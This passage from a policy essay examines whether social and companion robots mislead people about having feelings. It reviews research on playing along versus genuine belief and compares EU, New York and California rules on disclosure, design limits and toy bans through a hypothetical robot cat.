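Many people who talk as though a robot had feelings may be playing along, like Prescott's theatre audience. Prescott and Robillard point out that nobody accuses actors of deceiving the audience about who they are, and that toymakers raise little ethical concern by designing dolls and cuddly toys to win children's affection.

These comparisons have limits. A theatre audience knows when the play is over, and the actors do not ask it for money to help the characters. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a child may confide in an internet-connected toy without realising how others could use what she says, which is not a danger with an ordinary teddy bear. Prescott and Robillard themselves note that a robot can seem to talk like an adult while understanding less of a situation than a two-year-old. Someone who knows that a robot is a machine may therefore still overestimate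 how much it understands.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, develop the idea of playing along into a detailed theory of why people talk to a robot as if it were a person even though they know it is a machine. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of a person or animal, as they would a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They distinguish the raw object, the features of it that depict something, and the character that people imagine. For the puppet Kermit, these are the cloth, its froglike shape and movements, and a talking frog.

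One of Clark and Fischer's examples is Smooth, a robot that served water to three Danish adults and spoke to them in English. A woman they call Beth took a glass. When the robot said "Cheers!", she lifted the glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not have drunk with her. She then leaned towards her companions and spoke Danish, which would have been very impolite in front of a real English-speaking waiter. According to Clark and Fischer, Beth joined in a pretence, ignored the parts of the machine that did not fit it, and stepped out of it when she wanted to talk to her friends.

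One of her companions didn't speak to the robot and walked around it to see what it was carrying. That counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially to machines automatically, but it is easy to explain if people can choose whether to join in a pretence.

If Beth was pretending, she did not over-attribute anything. Clark and Fischer add that people recognise the designers, makers and owners who are responsible for a robot, just as they know that a puppet has a puppeteer. Rosero and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since few participants held anyone but the robot responsible for deceiving Anita.

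The theory is controversial, according to Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, and dozens of researchers commented on it when it appeared. Some argued that people in real encounters treat robots as actual social agents, not as depictions of them. Others said that more general mental processes explain the same behaviour, or that people see robots as a separate category of being. One commentator doubted that today's robots do enough to draw people into a story the way a film can.

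Critics also object that Clark and Fischer rely on what people visibly do and report. They cite evidence that explicit and implicit measures of mind perception do not correlate. Beth might therefore have regarded Smooth as an object while also having the impression that it was happy. Her switch to Danish wouldn't reveal that impression.

Carroll (2023) argues in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* that social robots blur the line between the character and the prop, in ways that may delight, confuse or mistreat people. In a film the line is clear. When Jack dies in *Titanic*, nobody thinks that Leonardo DiCaprio has died. But suppose a robot dog says that it is tired and needs to lie down. The tiredness belongs to the character, but the machine's battery may really be low. An owner cannot easily tell which of the dog's remarks describe the machine and which are part of the act, so she might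 start by pretending and end up believing some of them.

### What people mean by "lonely"

Since Datteri counts only beliefs as attributions, people who use mental words without believing them must mean something else, and he sets out several possibilities. Here they are for the owner who says that her robot dog is lonely:

| Position | What the owner believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The dog really is lonely. |
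| Eliminativism | The dog is not lonely. She may only be saying it to get her grandson to play with the dog. |
| Reductionism | The dog has no such feeling, but it is in a machine state that makes the word apt, such as having detected nobody for an hour. |
| Fictionalism | The dog is lonely in a story that she and her grandson have made up. |
| Agnosticism | She has no belief about it either way. |

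These positions can overlap. An owner who tells the story with her grandson probably also believes that the dog is not really lonely. She might also predict when it will whine by assuming that it is lonely. Datteri calls this instrumentalism and treats it separately because it is a decision to assume something, not a belief.

Only the realist is wrong about the robot dog's mind. Her daughter's explanation that the dog has no feelings would contradict something she believes, whereas the fictionalist can say that she already knew it. Datteri counts Clark and Fischer's theory as a form of fictionalism. The same person can hold different positions about different mental states. An owner might sincerely believe that her dog is pleased to see her but only pretend that it is lonely, so asking her in general whether robots have minds might not reveal her mistake.

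Datteri's analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how many people hold each position. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) provides some relevant data. It reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Participants rated Ray's mental capacities on 20 items, such as feeling happy and telling right from wrong, and answered yes or no when asked whether Ray had a mind.

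People rated Ray fairly high on basic abilities such as moving on its own, averaging between 4.6 and 5.5 out of 7 across the six studies, but these ratings were only weakly related to whether they said Ray had a mind. Ratings for feelings were lower, averaging below 4 in every study, but they were the best predictor of the yes-or-no answer. Each extra point for feelings multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.76, so a person with a 50% chance of saying yes would have a 64% chance if she gave Ray one more point. Ratings for social and moral abilities were not significantly related to the answer.

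Koban and Banks caution that this is only a correlation. People may have decided that Ray had a mind because it seemed to have feelings, or they may have decided first and then given it higher ratings for feelings to match. All six studies also used the same robot. Still, the result suggests that feelings, which capacity disclosure usually denies, are central to what people mean when they say a robot has a mind.

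In five of the studies, between 38% and 56% of participants said that Ray had a mind (the published figures for the sixth are inconsistent), but hardly any of Thellman and colleagues' Swedish participants credited today's robots with thoughts and intentions. The questions differed, and the Swedes could answer "don't know". The Swedes were also thinking about robots in general, whereas the others had just watched one handle a social situation with a human's help. People who are sceptical about robots in general may therefore be less sceptical about a particular robot they have watched.

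Even a yes does not prove that a participant held a realist belief. She could have said yes because she thought of Ray's software as its mind, without supposing that it was conscious of anything. With only two options, she had no way to explain this.

### Telling belief from pretence

People who describe a robot in mental terms or show it affection may believe it has a mind, or they may be pretending. To tell which, researchers need situations in which a believer and a pretender would behave differently.

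A person who makes sacrifices for a robot when she has no pretense to keep up may really believe that it has needs. A woman who misses a hospital appointment because nobody can look after her robot seal probably believes that it needs care, as probably does an owner who hires a house sitter for her robot.

Researchers could also examine what the supposed belief implies. An owner who sincerely thinks her robot dog gets lonely should expect it to be lonely in an empty house, even if it shows no sign of it. If she is instead making up a story with her grandson, there may be no answer to how the dog feels once they stop playing.

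Telling people that a robot dog has no feelings can help show whether they believed it had them or were only pretending. Someone who believed it and trusts the speaker should change her mind, while someone who was pretending should agree and carry on. The Dutch children who heard about Nao's limits gave it much lower ratings for thinking and feeling than the other children did. Unless they were only repeating what they had heard, this suggests that many of them would otherwise have believed Nao could think and feel. They felt almost as close to Nao as the other children did, so their closeness probably did not depend much on that belief.

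Switching easily in and out of a social response, as Beth did, is evidence of pretence. So is failing to act on a supposed belief when it matters. Most of the people who heard Nao's plea tried to switch it off anyway, and everyone in the robot version of Milgram's experiment gave the maximum shock. But many of Milgram's own participants also gave the maximum shock when they believed they were shocking a person, so being willing to hurt something does not prove that a person thinks it cannot feel.

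Some reactions to robots fit neither belief nor pretence. The people who felt torn about hitting Pepper with a mallet did not report a false belief, and they don't seem to have been pretending, because people can usually stop pretending when it becomes unpleasant. A manufacturer could exploit such a reaction without deceiving anyone. If a robot cries whenever its owner reaches for the off button, she may leave it running because she can't bear the sound, even though she is sure it feels nothing.

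## What should a rule against deceptive robot design require?

Imagine a company that sells a furry robot cat. The robot uses a language model to talk with its owner, stores what she tells it and sometimes asks how she is feeling. Whenever she comes home, it says "I missed you". A label on its collar reads "This is a machine".

A label saying that a robot is a machine is accurate, but it doesn't contradict a greeting like "I missed you." Lawmakers could require only the label (status disclosure), make the company add that the robot has no feelings (capacity disclosure), or limit the design so that the robot doesn't say it missed anyone. In December 2026, the main laws in force in the EU, New York and California mostly require status disclosure, and the American ones were written with chatbots in mind.

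### The law in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that put an AI system on the market to design it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the products the article covers.

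According to the European Commission, the notice must tell people explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial and non-human. A sentence in the manual or a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" is not enough. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually sufficient, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for users such as children and elderly people. The product must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about its nature.

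The exception for obvious cases could have exempted many companions. Frei and Sparzynski, two doctoral researchers in law, warned in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) that disclosure duties might lapse where emotional risks are greatest, because users of a companion app usually know that it is an AI. The Commission has since read the exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt about what the product is, and a company cannot rely on the exception if the product is open to vulnerable people for whom this is less obvious. A company has a stronger case if the product has visible mechanical parts and a weaker one if it closely resembles a living thing. The Commission says, for example, that a robotic pet that looks very like the real animal does not qualify.

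Other European rules go beyond disclosure. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour by using deceptive techniques or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This is close to the fourth principle, which also combines deception with exploitation. But significant harm is a high threshold, and a robot puppy that acts sad without a cheap monthly subscription might not meet it. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which could cover an advertisement claiming that a robot really loves its owner.

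New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) define an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Nothing in the definition limits it to software, so a robot that does all three appears to count.

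*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, as reproduced by Public.Law (2025), requires a spoken or written notice that the user is "not communicating with a human". The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

The section that became law does not require the notice to deny that the companion has human feelings, so a Replika user who thinks her chatbot is a bit sentient could read the required notice every day without finding anything that contradicts her. Some descriptions of the law do include such a requirement. PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, for example, gives a sample notice stating that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", and attributes it to an Assembly bill, A6767.

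California's SB 243, approved in October 2025, is narrower for adults. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires an operator to give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is interacting with AI and remind her every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break.

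SB 243 covers AI systems that people can talk to in ordinary language and that can meet a user's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that this definition is slightly broader than New York's, because the system need not remember the user or start conversations about feelings. SB 243 excludes voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so the exclusion would not apply to a talking companion robot.

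In September 2026 California approved two laws that limit design. One of them, Adam's Law (SB 1119), replaces SB 243's duties towards minors. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements start on July 1. It defines a child as anyone under 18, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). They must take the same care to prevent it from asking for purchases that it presents as necessary to maintain the relationship, which is almost exactly what the sad robot puppy does.

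The other law, SB 867, prohibits making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted 16 states with new chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 (JCOTS, *AI Chatbots*, 2026). Some state rules resemble SB 243. Maine, for instance, requires disclosure where a reasonable consumer might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person.

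Britain's BS 8611 treats deception and anthropomorphism as hazards, so a designer who follows it should consider a robot cat's greeting as well as its label. But the standard is guidance, and a company can sell a robot without following it.

### Does the robot cat comply?

The table applies each law to the robot cat, first with an adult owner and then with a nine-year-old. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are interpretations of the laws' wording.

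| Law | Kind of duty | Which robots it covers | Adult owner | Nine-year-old owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Status disclosure | Those that use AI and interact directly with people | Passes if she sees the label by first use, but probably needs reminders | Same, in words a child understands |
| New York | Status disclosure | Those that remember, ask about feelings and discuss personal matters | The label alone probably fails, because notices must recur | Same |
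| California, SB 243 | Status disclosure | Those that talk and can meet social needs | Passes even without the label, since nobody would take it for a human | Needs a notice that it is AI, and reminders every three hours |
| California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Status disclosure and limits on design | Same as SB 243 | Passes if the company has established that she is an adult | The greeting probably fails |
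| California, SB 867 | Ban on sale | Toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot | Does not apply if the robot is not a toy | Illegal to sell as a toy, whatever the label |

None of these disclosure duties stops the robot cat from telling an adult that it missed her. Under the EU's rule, the cat would have to disclose what it is if she asked whether it was alive. If she asked whether it had really missed her, it could say that it is an AI system, which is true but doesn't answer her question. If Danaher considered the greeting deception at all, he would call it superficial state deception, which a duty to disclose what the robot is does not address.

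The outcome also depends on details that may matter little to the owner. Suppose the company replaces the robot's speech with purring and has it rub against her hand when she comes in. The California laws would no longer apply, because they cover only robots with a natural language interface, and neither would New York's, which covers only those that engage in a dialogue. The EU's rule covers physical interaction, but not simple automated responses that involve no AI. A robot that purrs whenever a sensor detects the front door opening could therefore fall outside all of these laws, even though its owner might still believe it had missed her.

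SB 867 has a different gap. Its ban on sale might not apply if a company marketed the robot as a companion for the whole household instead of a toy. If a child then used the robot, Adam's Law could still restrict what it told her.

### Adding that the robot has no feelings

North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would require more than a label identifying an AI companion as a machine. According to Frei and Sparzynski, the companion would have to disclose that it is not human or sentient, that it is a statistical model built to mimic conversation, and that it has no emotions or personal preferences. Users would also have to acknowledge that they understood this. Frei and Sparzynski prefer this approach because it addresses what companion apps often imply in their advertising.

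The Dutch experiment with Nao gives some support to this kind of notice, but in that experiment an adult explained the robot's limits 14 times during a single meeting. Nobody has tested which message an owner would believe after a year with a robot that says "I missed you" every evening and wears a collar reading "This robot has no feelings."

The company could make the robot repeat the denial. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has proposed a legal requirement that robots continuously remind users that they are only machines and have no emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment and worry that it would spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. The owner would then hear no warning when she asks about the weather, but the robot would greet her with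 "I missed you" and immediately add that it is a machine and cannot miss anyone. It would be strange to design a robot to contradict itself this way, and simpler to remove the claim that it missed her.

### Stopping robots from claiming feelings

Adam's Law takes this approach for children, and some researchers want to extend it much further. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines by what they claim about themselves:

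| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When the framework permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | "Beep. Boop." | Suits delivery or cleaning robots |
| 1 | Humanlike features, but openly a machine | "I'm just a machine" | Should be the standard for most uses |
| 2 | Goals and independence, without emotions | "I'll think about it" | Only with a strong reason, such as better learning |
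| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | "I love our chats" | Only in rare, life-or-death cases |

The robot cat's label belongs at level 1 and its greeting at level 3. The levels are cumulative, so a machine that says it has emotions is at level 3 even if it is labeled a machine elsewhere. Under this proposal, the company would have to drop the greeting for adults as well as children, because no one's life depends on the greeting.

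Level 3 amounts to a proposal that companies should not build machines to seem conscious. It has a practical advantage over a general ban on deception, because a regulator can check what a robot says without first establishing what its designers intended or its owner believes. To comply, a company could replace "I missed you" with "Welcome home" and keep the rest of the product.

The line between levels 2 and 3 seems more useful than the line between 1 and 2. People often use words like "think" loosely about machines, and it is unclear that this harms anyone, though Babel and colleagues regard a chatbot that says "I think" as hiding the fact that it is performing statistical calculations. An owner who really believes that her robot misses her can lose money and sleep, so claims of feeling deserve stricter treatment.

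A ban on such claims would also need an exception for fiction. A robot that reads a child a story should be able to say "I'm frightened" in a rabbit's voice. This exception is harder to apply to companion robots, because the character and the product have the same name and there is no clear sign of when the fiction starts.

### Matching a robot's expression to its abilities

A robot can suggest a feeling with a purr or a sad face without claiming to have one. A broader rule would require every expressive feature to match something the robot can do or a state it is really in. If a robot cat turns its head towards whoever is speaking, it should be able to hear and respond to them. It should not nod along to a story about someone's day that it cannot follow, because nodding suggests that it understands.

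Robots could follow this rule without seeming dull. The cat could lie down when its battery is low, giving its owner true and useful information. When she comes home, it could say "You were out for six hours", which accurately shows that the robot detected her absence without suggesting that the absence was painful.

Złotowski's experiments and those with iCub give some reason for a rule to focus on emotional expression. A rule that only limited how human a robot looks would not cover the robot cat.

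Adam's Law includes a limit of this broader kind. By default, companion chatbots may not remember past conversations with children, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. According to the National Law Review, only a parent or guardian can change this setting. Memory is an ability rather than an expression, but Prescott expects shared memories to strengthen people's bonds with robots. A robot that forgot a child's name between conversations would be a less convincing friend, but also a worse tutor.

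### Testing what owners believe

Regulators could also require a company to test what its robot leads people to believe, without restricting the design. The company might lend the robot cat to 200 likely buyers for a month. The cat would greet half of them with "I missed you" and the other half with "Welcome home". An independent tester would then ask them whether the cat had felt anything while they were out, and whether they would arrange company for it during a holiday. If 30 of the 100 people in the first group thought it got lonely, compared with 5 of the 100 in the second, the greeting would be responsible for most of the first group's mistaken beliefs.

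Such a test would cover a purr as well as a sentence, and it would let a company keep a feature that misleads nobody. It would also show whether a label works. If the 30 fell to 10 with a label on the collar stating that the cat has no feelings, the company could argue for keeping the greeting.

Existing laws already contain parts of such a rule. The European Commission wants companies to consider how well informed and observant an average member of the likely audience is, but only when deciding whether it is obvious that the product is artificial. Adam's Law requires operators to test their designs on children and parents by January 2028 and every two years after that. The tests check whether people can find and use the safety controls, so an operator could pass even if most children believed the product was sad without them.

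The test has weaknesses. Someone must decide how many mistaken owners are too many. The questions would have to separate people who believe the robot is lonely from people who are playing along. People with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, so testers would have to watch for signs such as a person saving food for the robot. A month may also be too short to show the effects of caring for the robot for years.

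### Approving sensitive uses in advance

Sharkey and Sharkey would place the burden of proof on the companies that make and sell robots, as medicines regulation does with drug companies. A company would have to show that its robot did not cause psychological harm or undermine anyone's rights. Their proposal would prohibit uses involving babies, young children or vulnerable older people until the company produced convincing evidence of a benefit.

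They also suggest a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics had piloted one based on eight principles, including transparency, privacy and well-being, and they think it could be extended to cover deception. Separate rules would restrain marketing, such as the claim that a toy robot called Cozmo has "real emotions", and would stop robots that pose as friends from influencing what people buy by using what those people have told them.

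This proposal would address several harms that don't depend on false beliefs about a robot's feelings and that a label cannot prevent. An assessor could ask whether families visit less often after a care home buys the cats, or whether residents become distressed when one breaks.

It is hard to decide how much evidence a rule should demand. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a randomised trial as evidence that Paro can improve vulnerable people's well-being, but the meta-analysis that Prescott and Robillard cite is less encouraging. A strict regulator might therefore prohibit robot pets that many residents enjoy, while a lenient one might approve a robot based on a short trial run by its maker. Long-term harms are also hard to study before anyone has used a product for long, so approval would need to be provisional and require later reports on the product's effects.

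California has adopted parts of this approach for chatbots. Under Adam's Law, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and independent auditors will later check its safety controls. SB 867 is stricter than the Sharkeys' default because a company cannot lift the ban on a toy by proving that it is beneficial.

According to JCOTS, legislators who wait for firm evidence risk allowing harm that a law could have prevented, while acting now means relying on untested remedies. It cites social media as a warning against waiting, and recommends that legislators review any new law's effects once it is in force.

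### Protecting vulnerable users more strictly

The fourth principle singles out vulnerable users, and both Europe and California now impose stricter duties for some of them. This makes sense because a greeting that a robotics student takes as a joke can lead a woman with dementia to refuse a hospital appointment.

However, several people usually share a companion robot. If a grandmother buys the cat and her grandson visits at weekends, the company cannot easily give each of them a separate product. The robot could recognise who is speaking and change its behaviour, but that requires cameras or microphones that identify people in their home, which would add to the privacy risk that worried Bryson.

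Age is also easier to establish than cognitive decline. Adam's Law requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. No comparable check exists for dementia, and an owner who understood the robot when she bought it may not understand it five years later. The European approach avoids this problem because it is based on who is likely to use a product and doesn't require identifying each user. A company selling a robot to care homes would have to design it for residents with dementia from the start.

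### What would be lost by restricting social cues?

Banning everything that encourages people to see a mind in a robot would rule out useful social cues, making many robots harder to use and perhaps less safe. A robot that looks at a cup before picking it up lets a person move her hand out of the way, and one that pauses after a question shows her it is her turn to speak. Babel and colleagues concede that humanlike behaviour is difficult to avoid altogether, because people have to understand a robot's signals in human terms.

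This is a good objection to banning faces or gaze, but it hardly applies to a ban on robots claiming to have feelings. A person can hand a robot a cup without being told that it missed her. For most robots that do practical work, designers could drop such claims without losing much.

Companion robots are different, because their emotional expression may be the source of the benefit. A robot seal may calm a resident because it seems to enjoy being stroked. Babel and colleagues report that research casts doubt on whether a robot that is open about its lack of agency can be an effective tutor or companion. If that doubt is justified, their level 1 could protect users from a mistake but also take away the benefit they wanted from the robot.

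The Dutch studies have mixed results on whether honesty about a robot makes children feel less close to it. None of them removed an emotional expression, so they don't show how much a care home resident would miss one. A care home could test this by comparing the same robot with and without its contented noises, measuring residents' distress as well as their beliefs about the robot. Until then, it seems reasonable to let care homes use a purring robot under supervision, and to require a better justification for one that tells residents it is lonely.

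### Can regulators define and enforce a limit on design?

A regulator can easily check whether a robot has a label, but not whether it is "too humanlike." JCOTS recommends that laws target design features and lists anthropomorphic design among those associated with emotional risks. But it acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular features cause such harms across the population, so a company could fairly object if a regulator banned eyes on its robot because of those risks.

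Language models make a robot's speech harder to inspect. Older robots repeated lines that somebody had written, so an inspector could read the script. A model generates new sentences, and its developers cannot predict all of them. This may be why Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a claim of emotion instead of punishing every such claim. The law's wording leaves room for dispute, and courts may have to decide questions such as whether "I missed you" claims a capacity for emotion or only implies one.

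A narrower rule would be easier to apply. It could prohibit a robot from using a supposed need or feeling to make someone buy something, keep paying or stay longer. An inspector could cancel a subscription or reach for the off button, and record what the robot does. If it whimpers, the company would have to explain why. The rule would also protect an owner who knows that the robot feels nothing but cannot bear to hear it whimper, because it would not require her to have been deceived.

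This rule also needs less evidence about psychological harm, since it concerns how a company gets people's money and time. It would allow the robot cat's greeting as long as the company did not use it in this way. A regulator who also wanted to prevent the false belief itself would have to restrict the greeting or test how it affects owners.

### Should adults be free to choose?

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it costs little, leaves the product unchanged and lets people decide for themselves. An adult who knows that the greeting is an act may still enjoy coming home to it, and a law that banned the greeting would treat her as if she could not tell. Frei and Sparzynski also want any limits on humanlike features to leave room for a worthwhile experience.

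This argument assumes that she knows it is an act, which she can't learn from a status label. To respect her choice and also inform her, the manufacturer could sell the cat with "Welcome home" as its standard greeting and let her switch on "I missed you" herself. The setting could include an explanation that the robot says this for effect and that nothing suggests it feels anything. JCOTS makes a similar but more general recommendation for protective defaults that users can change.

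A person who has picked a greeting from a menu has some reason to doubt that it is sincere. But she may stop thinking about the menu after a few months, and a visitor who hears the greeting won't have seen the menu at all. The option also gives little protection to someone who cannot understand the explanation, so it suits a healthy adult's home better than a dementia ward. It should not cover appeals for money, because an owner who chooses affection has not agreed to be pressured.

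### What if a robot came to have feelings?

If Prescott is right that nobody can rule out real emotions in future machines, a law requiring a fixed statement that robots cannot feel could one day force a company to tell owners something false. The statement could also encourage owners to disregard a being that could suffer, which is the danger in cell III of Prescott's table.

Babel and colleagues, who support strict limits, call a machine's claim to selfhood "at present, an explicit lie", but are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient. The objection is to writing today's denials into law as permanent facts. It does not show that the denials are wrong now, because most current companion robots give no good reason to think that they feel anything.

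Bryson answered a similar worry by saying that transparency would then mean telling people about the machine's new nature. This works for the fourth principle, which prescribes no wording, but a notice written into a statute stays the same until legislators amend it. Legislators could instead require the company to give the best current account of what its product can do, and have a regulator revise the standard text as the evidence changes. The notice could also describe the evidence, as in "There is no good evidence that this robot has feelings." That wording is more cautious than "This robot cannot feel" and gives the owner almost the same reason not to hire a house sitter.

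A ban on robots claiming feelings does not force anyone to state a falsehood, because a robot can say "Welcome home" without denying that it has feelings. But if a machine did come to have feelings, the ban would prevent it from reporting them. Lawmakers could guard against this by giving the ban an expiry date, as California did with its ban on toys, or by allowing an exception where independent researchers find good evidence of feeling. The company's own word should not be enough, since it may profit from claiming that its robot is lonely.
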